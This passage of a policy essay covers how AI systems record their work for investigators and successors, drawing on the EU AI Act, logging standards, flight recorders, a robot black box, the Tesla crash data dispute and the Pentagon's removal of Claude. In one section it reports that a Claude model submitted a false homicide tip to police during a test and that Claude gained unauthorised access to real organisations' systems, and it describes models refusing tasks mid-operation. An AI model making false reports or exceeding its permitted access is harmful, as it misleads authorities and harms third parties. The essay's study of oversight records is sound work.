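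The Act has no comparable rule about resuming the work afterwards. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but leaves the choice to the provider. Article 14 does require that a person can halt the system "in a safe state". Engineers normally use that phrase for machinery that can no longer hurt anyone, so it seems a stretch to argue, as a lawyer might, that a benefits system hasn't stopped safely if it leaves hundreds of claims unresolved.

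### The two draft standards

Article 12 leaves the details of logging to technical standards, and two are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has reviewed a European standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act.

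The European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards body CEN, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances. Its examples are mostly technical, such as a change in accuracy, data quality or security status, but a note extends the definition to an expected change that does not occur. A log based on this definition could therefore show that an agent paid invoice INV-42 but never sent the receipt, an omission that an ordinary log would miss.

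Providers would not have to log every such event, because both drafts make the choice depend on risk. The European draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working as approved. This definition does not include a caseworker who has to continue the work. For irreversible harm, the draft requires logs to be kept longer, until someone can identify the harm and its cause. That rule might cover a family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal.

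The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), sets no fixed format for log entries, which could be anything from structured records to screenshots. It states that logs "can" be machine-readable or human-interpretable. In standards, "can" expresses a possibility, and a requirement would use "shall". The draft defines human-interpretable logs as those that people such as developers and auditors can understand without complex tools. It recommends, but does not require, that entries remain interpretable over time.

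The technical documentation must specify the log's data structures, so a successor could at least look up what a field called "status 7" means. It must also justify the criteria for choosing which events to log. According to the draft's introduction, nobody fully knows what is important to log until a system is running, which is a good reason to have a successor try taking over early.

Neither standard is finished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the international one had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. The Luxembourg government's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development in July. CEN plans to publish the European standard, prEN 18229-1, on 30 May 2027, which would leave the Commission about six months to complete its review before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

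To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the final vote if the response to the draft is positive. Comments on the draft would then have to wait for the next edition. If prEN 18229-1 skips the vote, a request that it cover handovers to people would not affect the first edition.

### The interaction-trace gap

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that ordinary logs omit much of what happens between people and an AI system. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible or from checks that nobody really carries out. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum record to fill it. This table gives hypothetical examples of such a record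 in a benefits office.

| Proposed part of the record | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | "From 14:00, the system may no longer refuse claims. Ms Lind decides." |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Officially it advises, but staff have approved all of its last 300 recommendations. |
| Oversight checkpoints | A person had to check this refusal, and did so at 15:10. |
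| Repair episodes | The claimant corrected the system's mistake about her rent. |
| Grounding signals (signs that the person and the system understand each other) | The claimant confirmed which document the office wanted. |
| Final decision ownership | Ms Lind made the decision. |

Most of this would help a successor, especially the entries on authority. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, the observed role could have shown how closely officials followed ChatGPT's answers. But none of the six parts lists what the office still has to do.

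The paper compares this record with other proposals and illustrates it with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case, Moffatt v. Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. In 2024 a tribunal held the airline responsible. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, which shows that the other party may have the best record of a promise. The examples help explain the proposal but don't test whether people would make better decisions with the additional records.

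The paper also argues that ordinary logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. The second claim seems more convincing, because Article 14 is about what people can understand and do.

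### Resuming 500 benefit claims

Suppose that in 2029 a benefits office withdraws an AI system that decides claims, and staff must take over its 500 open cases. The system complied with the Act. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding gaps in compliance, checks logs for the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. This system's log has all of these fields. The latest entry for claim 317 might read: "Benefits system 4.2. 3 March, 10:14. Input: document 88213. Output: hold. Operator: none. Risk flags: none."

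The claimant, Ms Novak, has no tenancy agreement. In a chat that morning, the system told her that a letter from her landlord would do instead, and that the office would pay her from 1 March if the letter arrived by the 20th.

| What the staff need | What the Act does | What they would have for claim 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | Requires it in part, where it bears on risk or monitoring | The claim is on hold |
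| Commitments in progress | Permits a record but does not require one | Nothing in the log entry about the letter, the 20th or the backdated payment |
| Reasons for past decisions | Gives some people a right to an explanation on request, and otherwise only permits a record | Probably nothing, because Ms Novak has not asked |
| Working know-how | Requires instructions and trained overseers for the system, but has no rule about doing its work without it | A manual, and colleagues who supervised the system |
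| Access | Requires that overseers can override and stop the system, but has no rule about access afterwards | The office's own logins, but not any that only the system held |

The provider could also log the chat, as many would, but the staff would then have to find the promise. If each of the 500 claims had 40 entries, a person reading one entry every ten seconds would need about 56 hours to read all 20,000. An ordinary search for "landlord" might find Ms Novak's promise, but the staff wouldn't know which words to search for in the other 499 cases.

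A dedicated field for promises would make this much easier, as long as the system filled it in even when there were none, as doctors do with the action list in I-PASS. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a missing field may mean the event did not happen, the software failed to record it, or an older version of the log recorded it differently.

Retention could be a problem for the oldest claims. Suppose 60 of the 500 had been open for eight months and the provider had kept logs for only six. The first two months would be missing for all 60, and that may be when the system decided which documents to accept. The provider might have broken the law by deleting those logs, since six months is hardly a suitable period for claims that take eight, but a penalty wouldn't recover them.

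The staff who supervised the system are probably the office's best choice to take over its work. The Act requires them to be competent and to understand the system's limitations, and they may remember which of its decisions they had to reverse. But the Act doesn't require them to practise deciding claims without the system, and someone who has mostly approved its recommendations for two years may be slow at first.

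Apart from the Act, national law normally requires a public authority to keep case files and to give reasons when it refuses a claim, so Ms Novak's application, her income and any formal letters should be on file. The most likely losses are informal, such as a promise in a chat or a habit of accepting landlords' letters.

### Logs that a layperson can read

The Act does not require logs that a layperson can read. The nearest rule, in Article 13, requires the provider's instructions to be comprehensible to deployers and to describe, where relevant, how they can collect, store and interpret the logs. A clear manual would satisfy this rule even if the logs themselves were hard to read.

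The manual may be of little use if the log can be read only with the provider's software. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, states that most agents write logs in their own format to their own database. The post is about whether a regulator can trust such a record. Staff who take over may also be unable to read it if the software disappears along with the system.

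Article 12 does not require logging for systems outside the high-risk lists. Such systems would normally include the hospital's purchasing agent and an agent that maintains ordinary office software, even if the organisation could hardly function without them. Other rules may still require some records. *Authorization Architectures* mentions PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security rules, which would require audit records if the purchasing agent handled card data. Those records would help to trace a payment but not a promise to accept two deliveries.

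Several proposals go further than the Act. *TRACE* (2026) would bar an agent from making any lasting change without a structured record of its reasoning and a verdict on it. *Article 14 at runtime*, another post on the Commission's forum, argues that the Act's oversight rules already require a recorded reason each time an agent attempts a consequential action. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a record that would let a reader reconstruct a decision and its context, including the available data, the model version, the thresholds and any human override.

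None of these proposes a log in plain language, and they would mainly help auditors. Some require reasons, but a model's stated reason may not be its real one. A list of unfinished commitments would be easier to check, because Ms Novak can confirm what the system promised her.

A short rule could require deployers to be able to print, at any time, a list of open cases showing in ordinary language what the organisation has promised, what it is waiting for and who decides next. An inspector could test compliance by checking whether a caseworker who had never used the system understood ten of the entries. A benefits office or a hospital can put the same requirement in its contract with the provider without waiting for a law.

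Some developers want tamper-proof logs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* was written by a developer who is building a tool that signs each action with a key the agent does not hold. The tool links each signature to the one before, so that any later change, such as one made after a scandal, is visible. But if the agent wrote "landlord's letter not accepted" when it had told Ms Novak the opposite, the signed log would still contain the error.

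### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Benefit claims contain details of people's health, income and family life, so a full log of them may attract thieves and curious staff. The Act lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. Logs can also compromise employees' privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging to meet Article 12. Its log identified the customer's organisation but not the individual who had checked a result, which Article 12(3) requires for biometric identification. Adding individuals would have meant changing the login system and might have conflicted with their privacy.

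Both draft standards define a process for removing identifying details from logs. An anonymous log is enough to detect a rise in refusals, but a caseworker can't use it to resume claim 317 because they have to know whose claim it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that a log can refer to material stored elsewhere under access controls instead of copying it. The entry for claim 317 would then point to Ms Novak's file, and only people allowed to open the file could read her details.

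A successor also needs the record for less time than an investigator does. Once the office has received the landlord's letter and paid Ms Novak, nobody needs the note about the 20th to continue the work. The office could delete handover notes when it closes a case and keep a sparser log for audits. That log would not be enough for someone investigating a pattern of unfair decisions years later, so the privacy objection is much stronger against keeping everything for investigators than against keeping notes for successors.

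The technical burden of logging is a weaker objection, at least for text. The international draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, which may matter for a camera network that produces data continuously. But if a benefits office handled 100,000 claims a year, with 40 log entries of 500 bytes each per claim, the year's logs would total two gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. The greater burden is the time people spend reading the logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly points out that recording every token an agent generates produces thousands of events with no clear sign of where a decision was made.

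Providers may also worry that detailed logs would reveal how their systems work. Intermediate steps and model settings might be valuable to a competitor, but a record such as "Ms Novak may send a letter from her landlord by the 20th" would not be. An authority can demand the logs that a provider controls, but Article 78 requires the authority to protect any trade secrets in them. Deployers have no equally clear right to logs on the provider's servers, and a provider may be slow to help a customer that has just left.

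## Flight recorders and the proposed ethical black box for robots

The EU's AI Act lets providers choose most of what their systems log. Aviation authorities allow much less choice, and accident investigators can usually read the record of an aircraft they have never seen. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders, or "black boxes", since 1958, and two researchers in Britain have proposed a similar recorder for robots.

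### How aviation makes a machine's record readable

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 parameters, or kinds of measurement. They include altitude, airspeed, engine thrust, the position of the pilots' controls and the position of the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. By comparing the two positions, an investigator can distinguish a pilot who pulled back too hard from an aircraft that didn't respond. The recorder must hold at least the last 25 hours of flight. Many aircraft record more than the required 88 parameters, and *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) puts the figure for modern aircraft at more than 1,000.

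The recorder also has to survive the crash. The usual test standard includes an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month at the water pressure 6,000 metres down. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and investigators could still read its recorders after almost two years on the seabed.

What they read at first is a stream of numbers. In an invented example, one slot in the stream holds the reading 2,150, on a scale from 0 to 4,095. The aircraft's documentation might give this rule for its pitch, the angle of its nose above the horizon:

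pitch in degrees = reading × 360 / 4,096 − 180

The nose was therefore about 9 degrees up. Without the conversion formula, 2,150 could just as well be a fuel level or a temperature. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, requires airlines to keep these formulas up to date so that investigators can turn the readings into ordinary units.

In the United States, those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which neither regulates airlines nor builds aircraft and so has little reason to overlook a fault. The manufacturer and the airline usually help interpret the data, but the Board holds the recorders and runs the investigation. The airline must preserve the recordings until the Board takes custody of the recorders.

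The duty to preserve recordings after an accident is easy to get wrong. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the flight data survived, but nobody stopped the separate cockpit voice recorder in time. It held only two hours of sound and recorded over the accident. Later that year, Congress required 25-hour voice recorders on new airliners.

### From the 2017 proposal to the 2022 draft

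In 2017, the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. They called it "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to put robots among people without such a box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the most ambitious version, in which the box would record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. An investigator could then discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

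An ethical black box could plausibly show why a robot acted as it did if the robot follows explicit rules. If a care robot grabbed someone's arm, the box might show that the robot had put the rule about preventing falls ahead of the rule against touching people. For a robot controlled by a neural network, the box would instead contain lists of numbers, or a stated reason that may not be the real one.

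The 2022 draft standard is more modest. It covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people, and specifies a software module that receives data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision-making. Data flows only from the robot to the module, so that recording can't affect what the robot does. The module keeps three types of record.

| Type of record | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
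| Meta data | One | The robot's name and manufacturer, the recorder's version, and how to contact the person responsible |
| Data data | One | How many records the module holds, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Sensor readings, motor commands and actual positions, camera images, sound, text commands and replies, and decisions |

Every record has a date, a time to the millisecond and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the contents. A damaged record no longer matches its checksum, though someone who altered a record deliberately could calculate a new one. Robot data records must also include the time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's.

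The draft gives a sample record for a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. These are some of its fields.

| Stored text | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ebbD 2022:04:20 | 20 April 2022 |
| ebbT 16:40:20:000 | 20 seconds after 16:40 |
| actV 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe 006:0.23 | Reading from infrared sensor 6 |
| decC 0020:obstacle detected | Decision number 20, and the reason for it |

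Six of the other infrared sensors read 0.05 and one read 0.15, so the obstacle was presumably nearest to sensor 6. According to a note beside the last field, the robot was turning left to avoid something on its right. But the note is not part of the record, and under the draft, each manufacturer or operator decides what the decision numbers mean. Without that company's list of meanings, decision 20 might be a turn, a stop or a spoken warning. An airline has to keep the equivalent list for its aircraft, and the draft would be much stronger if it required companies to store their lists in the recorder.

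The draft also requires very little data. A robot data record must have its size, its dates and times, and its checksum, while every sensor reading, motor position and decision is optional. This makes the format easy to fit to different robots, but a manufacturer could comply with it and record almost nothing about what a robot did. (The sample record itself omits the time on the robot's clock, one of the few required fields.)

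### Halt, run and the oldest records

The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten, and commands from people whenever they occur. Its example sequence shows why accurate times matter. A user types "Halt" at 27.1 seconds past 08:40. The command "Run" comes eight records later, between entries for 38 and 40 seconds, but has the same time as "Halt". This is surely a copying mistake, and a reader can correct it from the order of the records. After a real accident, someone would have to work out from such records whether the robot was supposed to be moving.

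When the module is full, it overwrites the oldest robot data first. The camera images in that example are 307,200 bytes each, and the format doubles their size. A robot that recorded one every ten seconds would produce about 5.3 gigabytes a day and fill a 128-gigabyte card in a little over three weeks. Investigators would have ample data on a fall that happened the day before, but the record of what the robot told a resident's daughter a month earlier would already have been overwritten.

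The sample records name two common research robots: NAO, a small humanoid made by Aldebaran, and the e-puck, a wheeled robot that fits in a hand. One record also refers to version 1.2 of a program called PyEBB, so the researchers presumably had working software by then.

The document was draft 0.1, a request for comments, and Winfield and colleagues planned further drafts. They hoped manufacturers would sell general-purpose recorders and regulators would require them. No regulator seems to have required them yet. Winfield also chaired the group that developed IEEE 7001, a transparency standard published in 2022, which grades autonomous systems partly by how well they serve accident investigators.

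### The missing crash data in the Benavides case

The lack of such a standard matters most when a manufacturer holds the data about its own machine's accident. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. He looked away to retrieve a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked SUV at highway speed. The SUV spun into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and killed her (Fortune, 2025). Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

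Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed video and other data into a single file and sent it to Tesla's server, according to Electrek's (2025) account of the trial transcript. Electrek is a news site about electric vehicles. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

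About two months later David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, took the unit behind the wrecked car's central screen and the Autopilot computer, which still contained the file, to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from the screen unit onto Riso's memory stick and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that the Autopilot computer had stayed off during the visit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data then. An engineer who testified for the plaintiffs explained that switching the computer on can start a software update, which might destroy the file.

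Angulo and the Benavides family tried for years to get the data from Tesla. In 2024 their lawyers retrieved both parts from the Highway Patrol and turned to the hacker greentheonly, who had long experience taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, and the two sides eventually agreed that he could work from an exact copy of its contents. He found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the file in 2019.

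Tesla then told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" and hadn't been able to find the file. But a Tesla Autopilot engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server's copy, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's explanation. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

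The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had planned a path straight through where the couple were standing. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. The data did not settle what the car should have done. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the same video proved he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

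In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million. Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict and called the dispute over the data irrelevant.

### What an open format would have changed

Many cars carry a simpler device, an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. The engineering body IEEE published a standard for these recorders in 2004 and revised it in 2021. US rules require carmakers that install these recorders to make sure anyone can buy a tool to read the data. But the rules don't cover the camera images or Autopilot's planned path, which were central to the Florida trial.

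Tesla stores its fuller record in a proprietary format. The car safety expert Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), said that a memory card behind the dashboard can hold data dating back to the car's purchase, but that the data is "super painful" to extract. With a published format and a standard reading tool, Riso could probably have gone to an independent laboratory in 2019.

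The format was only part of the problem. Greentheonly needed only minutes to recover the data once he had a safe copy, but it had taken years to establish that the file existed and obtain it undamaged. A published format would not have stopped the car from marking its copy for deletion, or given Riso access to Tesla's server. For that, Riso needed other parts of the aviation system, especially a duty to preserve the data and an investigator who did not depend on the manufacturer's technician. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

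An organisation whose AI provider holds the only full record could be in Riso's position, and might not even know which files to ask for.

### A false police tip and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had full records of its agents and the right to read them, but still took months to notice some of their actions. In July 2026 it ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" in the area. The test's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

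The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. On 28 September, 72 days later, Anthropic discovered what had happened. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, after finishing its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

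Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other kinds of unintended action and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The tip was easy to recognise as invented once somebody looked, because the web page contained no description that anyone could match. Anthropic provisionally believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

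An earlier investigation shows that even finding such events is hard. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

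The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, one person working full time would have needed about 400 years to read the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

This is fairly reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have found all four about one time in 16, and the staff who designed the actual search already knew what the four looked like. They were also searching for serious incidents, and a short, polite message to the police might not have looked like one. The false tip became known 19 days after Anthropic published the results.

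METR's role resembles that of an air accident investigator. Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent, whereas an airline can't decline an official investigation. METR's involvement was useful before it had read anything, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing material for it.

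Airlines also analyse their flight records when nothing has gone wrong. European rules require operators of large aeroplanes to analyse data from routine flights, typically with software that flags events such as an unusually steep approach. Somebody has to decide in advance what the software should treat as unusual. An AI company could start with a list of everything its agents send to outsiders. The entry "18 July, 23:27: submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police" would have stood out to almost anyone reading such a list, even if the transcript behind it was one of millions.

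### What a recorder would have to add for a successor

Pilots taking over an aircraft read its maintenance log rather than the flight data recorder, which is kept for investigators. US rules require the captain to enter every mechanical fault in the log at the end of a flight. Before the next departure, that flight's captain must find out the status of each fault. An entry such as "Left landing light out, part ordered" tells the next crew what they need to know, though it is little use for reconstructing a crash.

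The ethical black box has no equivalent of the maintenance log. Suppose a care-home robot tells a resident, Mr Hale, at 14:32 that it will remind him to take his tablet at six, and a nurse switches it off at five because of a faulty wheel. If the robot had been running since eight in the morning at the draft's suggested rates, its recorder would hold more than 19,000 records from that day, one of which would contain the promise as a text reply. An investigator could find that record later and explain why Mr Hale had missed his tablet, but the nurse needs to know about the promise before six.

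A fourth type of record, for commitments, would meet that need.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | Remind Mr Hale to take his tablet |
| Due | 18:00 today |
| Who relies on it | Mr Hale, and the nurse who left the reminder to the robot |
| Source | Text reply at 14:32 |
| Who takes over if the robot stops | Nurse on duty |
| Status | Open |

The recorder would have to keep every open commitment, however old, instead of overwriting it like a sensor reading. It would also need to send the list of open commitments to a screen that the nurses could read with the robot switched off. If nothing was outstanding, the screen should show that explicitly, as an I-PASS action list does, along with the time of the last update.

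Investigators need the original entries to stay unchanged, so when the robot gave the reminder, the recorder would add a second entry to close the commitment. The screen would show only commitments without a closing entry. Nurses would have a short list, and an investigator could still see which commitments had been open at five o'clock.

A list for daily use need not compromise the recorder, which is supposed to be passive, because nurses can read the list without the robot having access to it. If they closed a commitment themselves, their entry could go into the recorder without being sent back to the robot. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict with passivity in their hope that a robot could answer the question "Why did you just do that?", since the robot would have to read its own recorder.

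The more serious weakness is that the software would have to recognise when the robot makes a promise. It might not count "I'll see what I can do about the window" as one, although Mr Hale would expect something to happen. A second program could search the robot's replies in the detailed record for promises missing from the list, and a nurse could check a few of them each week. The same check would work on a purchasing agent's chats with suppliers.

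For a purchasing agent, each entry should also name who can issue a login to the supplier's website, since passwords shouldn't be on a list that many people can read.

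## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its systems

Much of the evidence on takeovers comes from experiments and accidents. A large real case occurred in 2026, when the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks during the war with Iran.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons and the law was inadequate for surveillance with AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier must not restrict the military's use of a critical tool.

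On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which US law defines as a risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. He gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

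Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because it rested on two different laws, and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company provisionally on 26 March and finally on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In Washington, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law, then upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon kept removing Claude throughout, and even Lin accepted that it could choose its own AI suppliers.

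The Pentagon missed its deadline, though apparently not by much. The six months it had from the designation ended on 3 September. A week later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, estimated that 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael didn't explain what the 90% was a share of. If it was a share of systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most heavily used.

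He also said all Maven work had moved "months ago", but didn't give a date. Maven is a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, made by the software company Palantir. On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

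### What Claude held, and what it didn't

Claude seems to have held little of the military's information. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat "on top" of existing software, turned large amounts of material into readable summaries, and had no connection to anything that could act in the real world, such as a weapon command. The underlying databases remained after Claude was gone. In March an official told Reuters that staff were searching some large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, according to Air Force Times. This was presumably slower, but it shows they could still open the data.

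Anthropic didn't hold much of the work either. The military used a special version called Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access the model once the department had deployed it, and couldn't directly see how the department used it. The software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see those scores. The department therefore didn't have to ask the company it was expelling to return its records, as it might have if Anthropic had stored the conversations on its own servers.

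The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates, so any copy of Claude it kept would gradually have fallen behind newer models. The majority in Washington worried about a more abrupt failure, with "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. A model can refuse a task because of its training, without any action by its maker. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. If a model refused halfway through urgent work, people would have to take over without notice, and a six-month phase-out is little guide to how they would manage.

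### Thirty lines of instructions

Contractors had to find where they used Claude before they could replace it. The Pentagon ordered them to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

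Removing Claude also meant dealing with what people had built around it. Maven used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, and one of Reuters' sources expected Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers were frustrated at losing agents they had created to search vast amounts of data.

These prompts and workflows are operational state, because the next steps of the work depend on them. Suppose an army supply officer has a workflow that reads maintenance reports each morning and lists the trucks waiting for parts. Its prompt has grown to thirty lines, including an instruction to ignore part numbers in brackets, because those are obsolete. The officer added another instruction, to check each report twice, because Claude kept missing the second fault on trucks that had two.

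A person can read all thirty lines of the prompt, so it is far more legible than weights or an encrypted history. But nothing in it distinguishes the line about obsolete parts, which any successor needs, from the line that compensates for a weakness of Claude's. A different model might follow the second line too literally and list every truck twice. To find out, the officer has to run old reports through the new model and compare the lists. If a base had 200 such workflows and each took half a day to test, one person would need 100 working days, or about five months.

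Ordinary programs that Claude Code had written were probably less trouble, since they can run without it.

### Permission to run, and habits to unlearn

A replacement model needs permission to operate on a classified network, much as a human successor needs a login and the authority to act. Getting that permission can take a long time. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

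Users also have to learn what mistakes the new model tends to make. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, expected the risk to rise slightly at first because people would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The supply officer knows to check trucks with two faults. The new model might get those right but confuse two depots with similar names, which the officer has never had reason to check. Heavy users have the most to relearn, and they probably never wrote down most of what they knew about Claude's mistakes.

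### Minutes, months or no impact

People close to the work disagreed widely about how hard the change would be, and most had a stake in the answer.

| Speaker | Claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| A source close to Palantir, March | It is "simple" to exchange one model for another | Palantir needed to keep the military's business without Claude |
| Pentagon staff and contractors, March | Recertification could take months, and Claude is better than its rivals | Many of them liked Claude and would have to redo their work |
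| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, March | Certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months | He had helped the military adopt AI chatbots |
| Lauren Kahn, March | Approvals are slow, and users have to learn a new model's faults | None that is obvious |
| Emil Michael, September | The change has "been great", and Maven's users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT | He led the talks with Anthropic and has to defend the result |
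| Shyam Sankar, October | The change had no operational impact | He says that the ability to switch models drives Palantir's commercial growth |

On the day of the ban, a defence official admitted that it would be a "huge pain in the ass" to disentangle Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The admission deserves some weight because it didn't help the department's case. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which suggests he didn't expect to replace it easily.

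The claims conflict less than they seem, because they are about different things. Changing which model a program calls may well take minutes, and getting approval and rebuilding the workflows may well take months. "No operational impact" presumably means no mission suffered, which could be true even if thousands of staff lost weeks of work.

Saunders's estimate looks too long for most of this work. If Michael's figure is right, 90% of it had moved in a little over six months, about half of Saunders's lower figure. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), so much of the move probably happened over the summer. Vincent describes the move as fast-tracked. A direct order from the President presumably speeds up approval, and an organisation without one might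 wait much longer. Reviewers may also have checked the replacements less thoroughly than they had checked Claude, but this can't be settled from public information.

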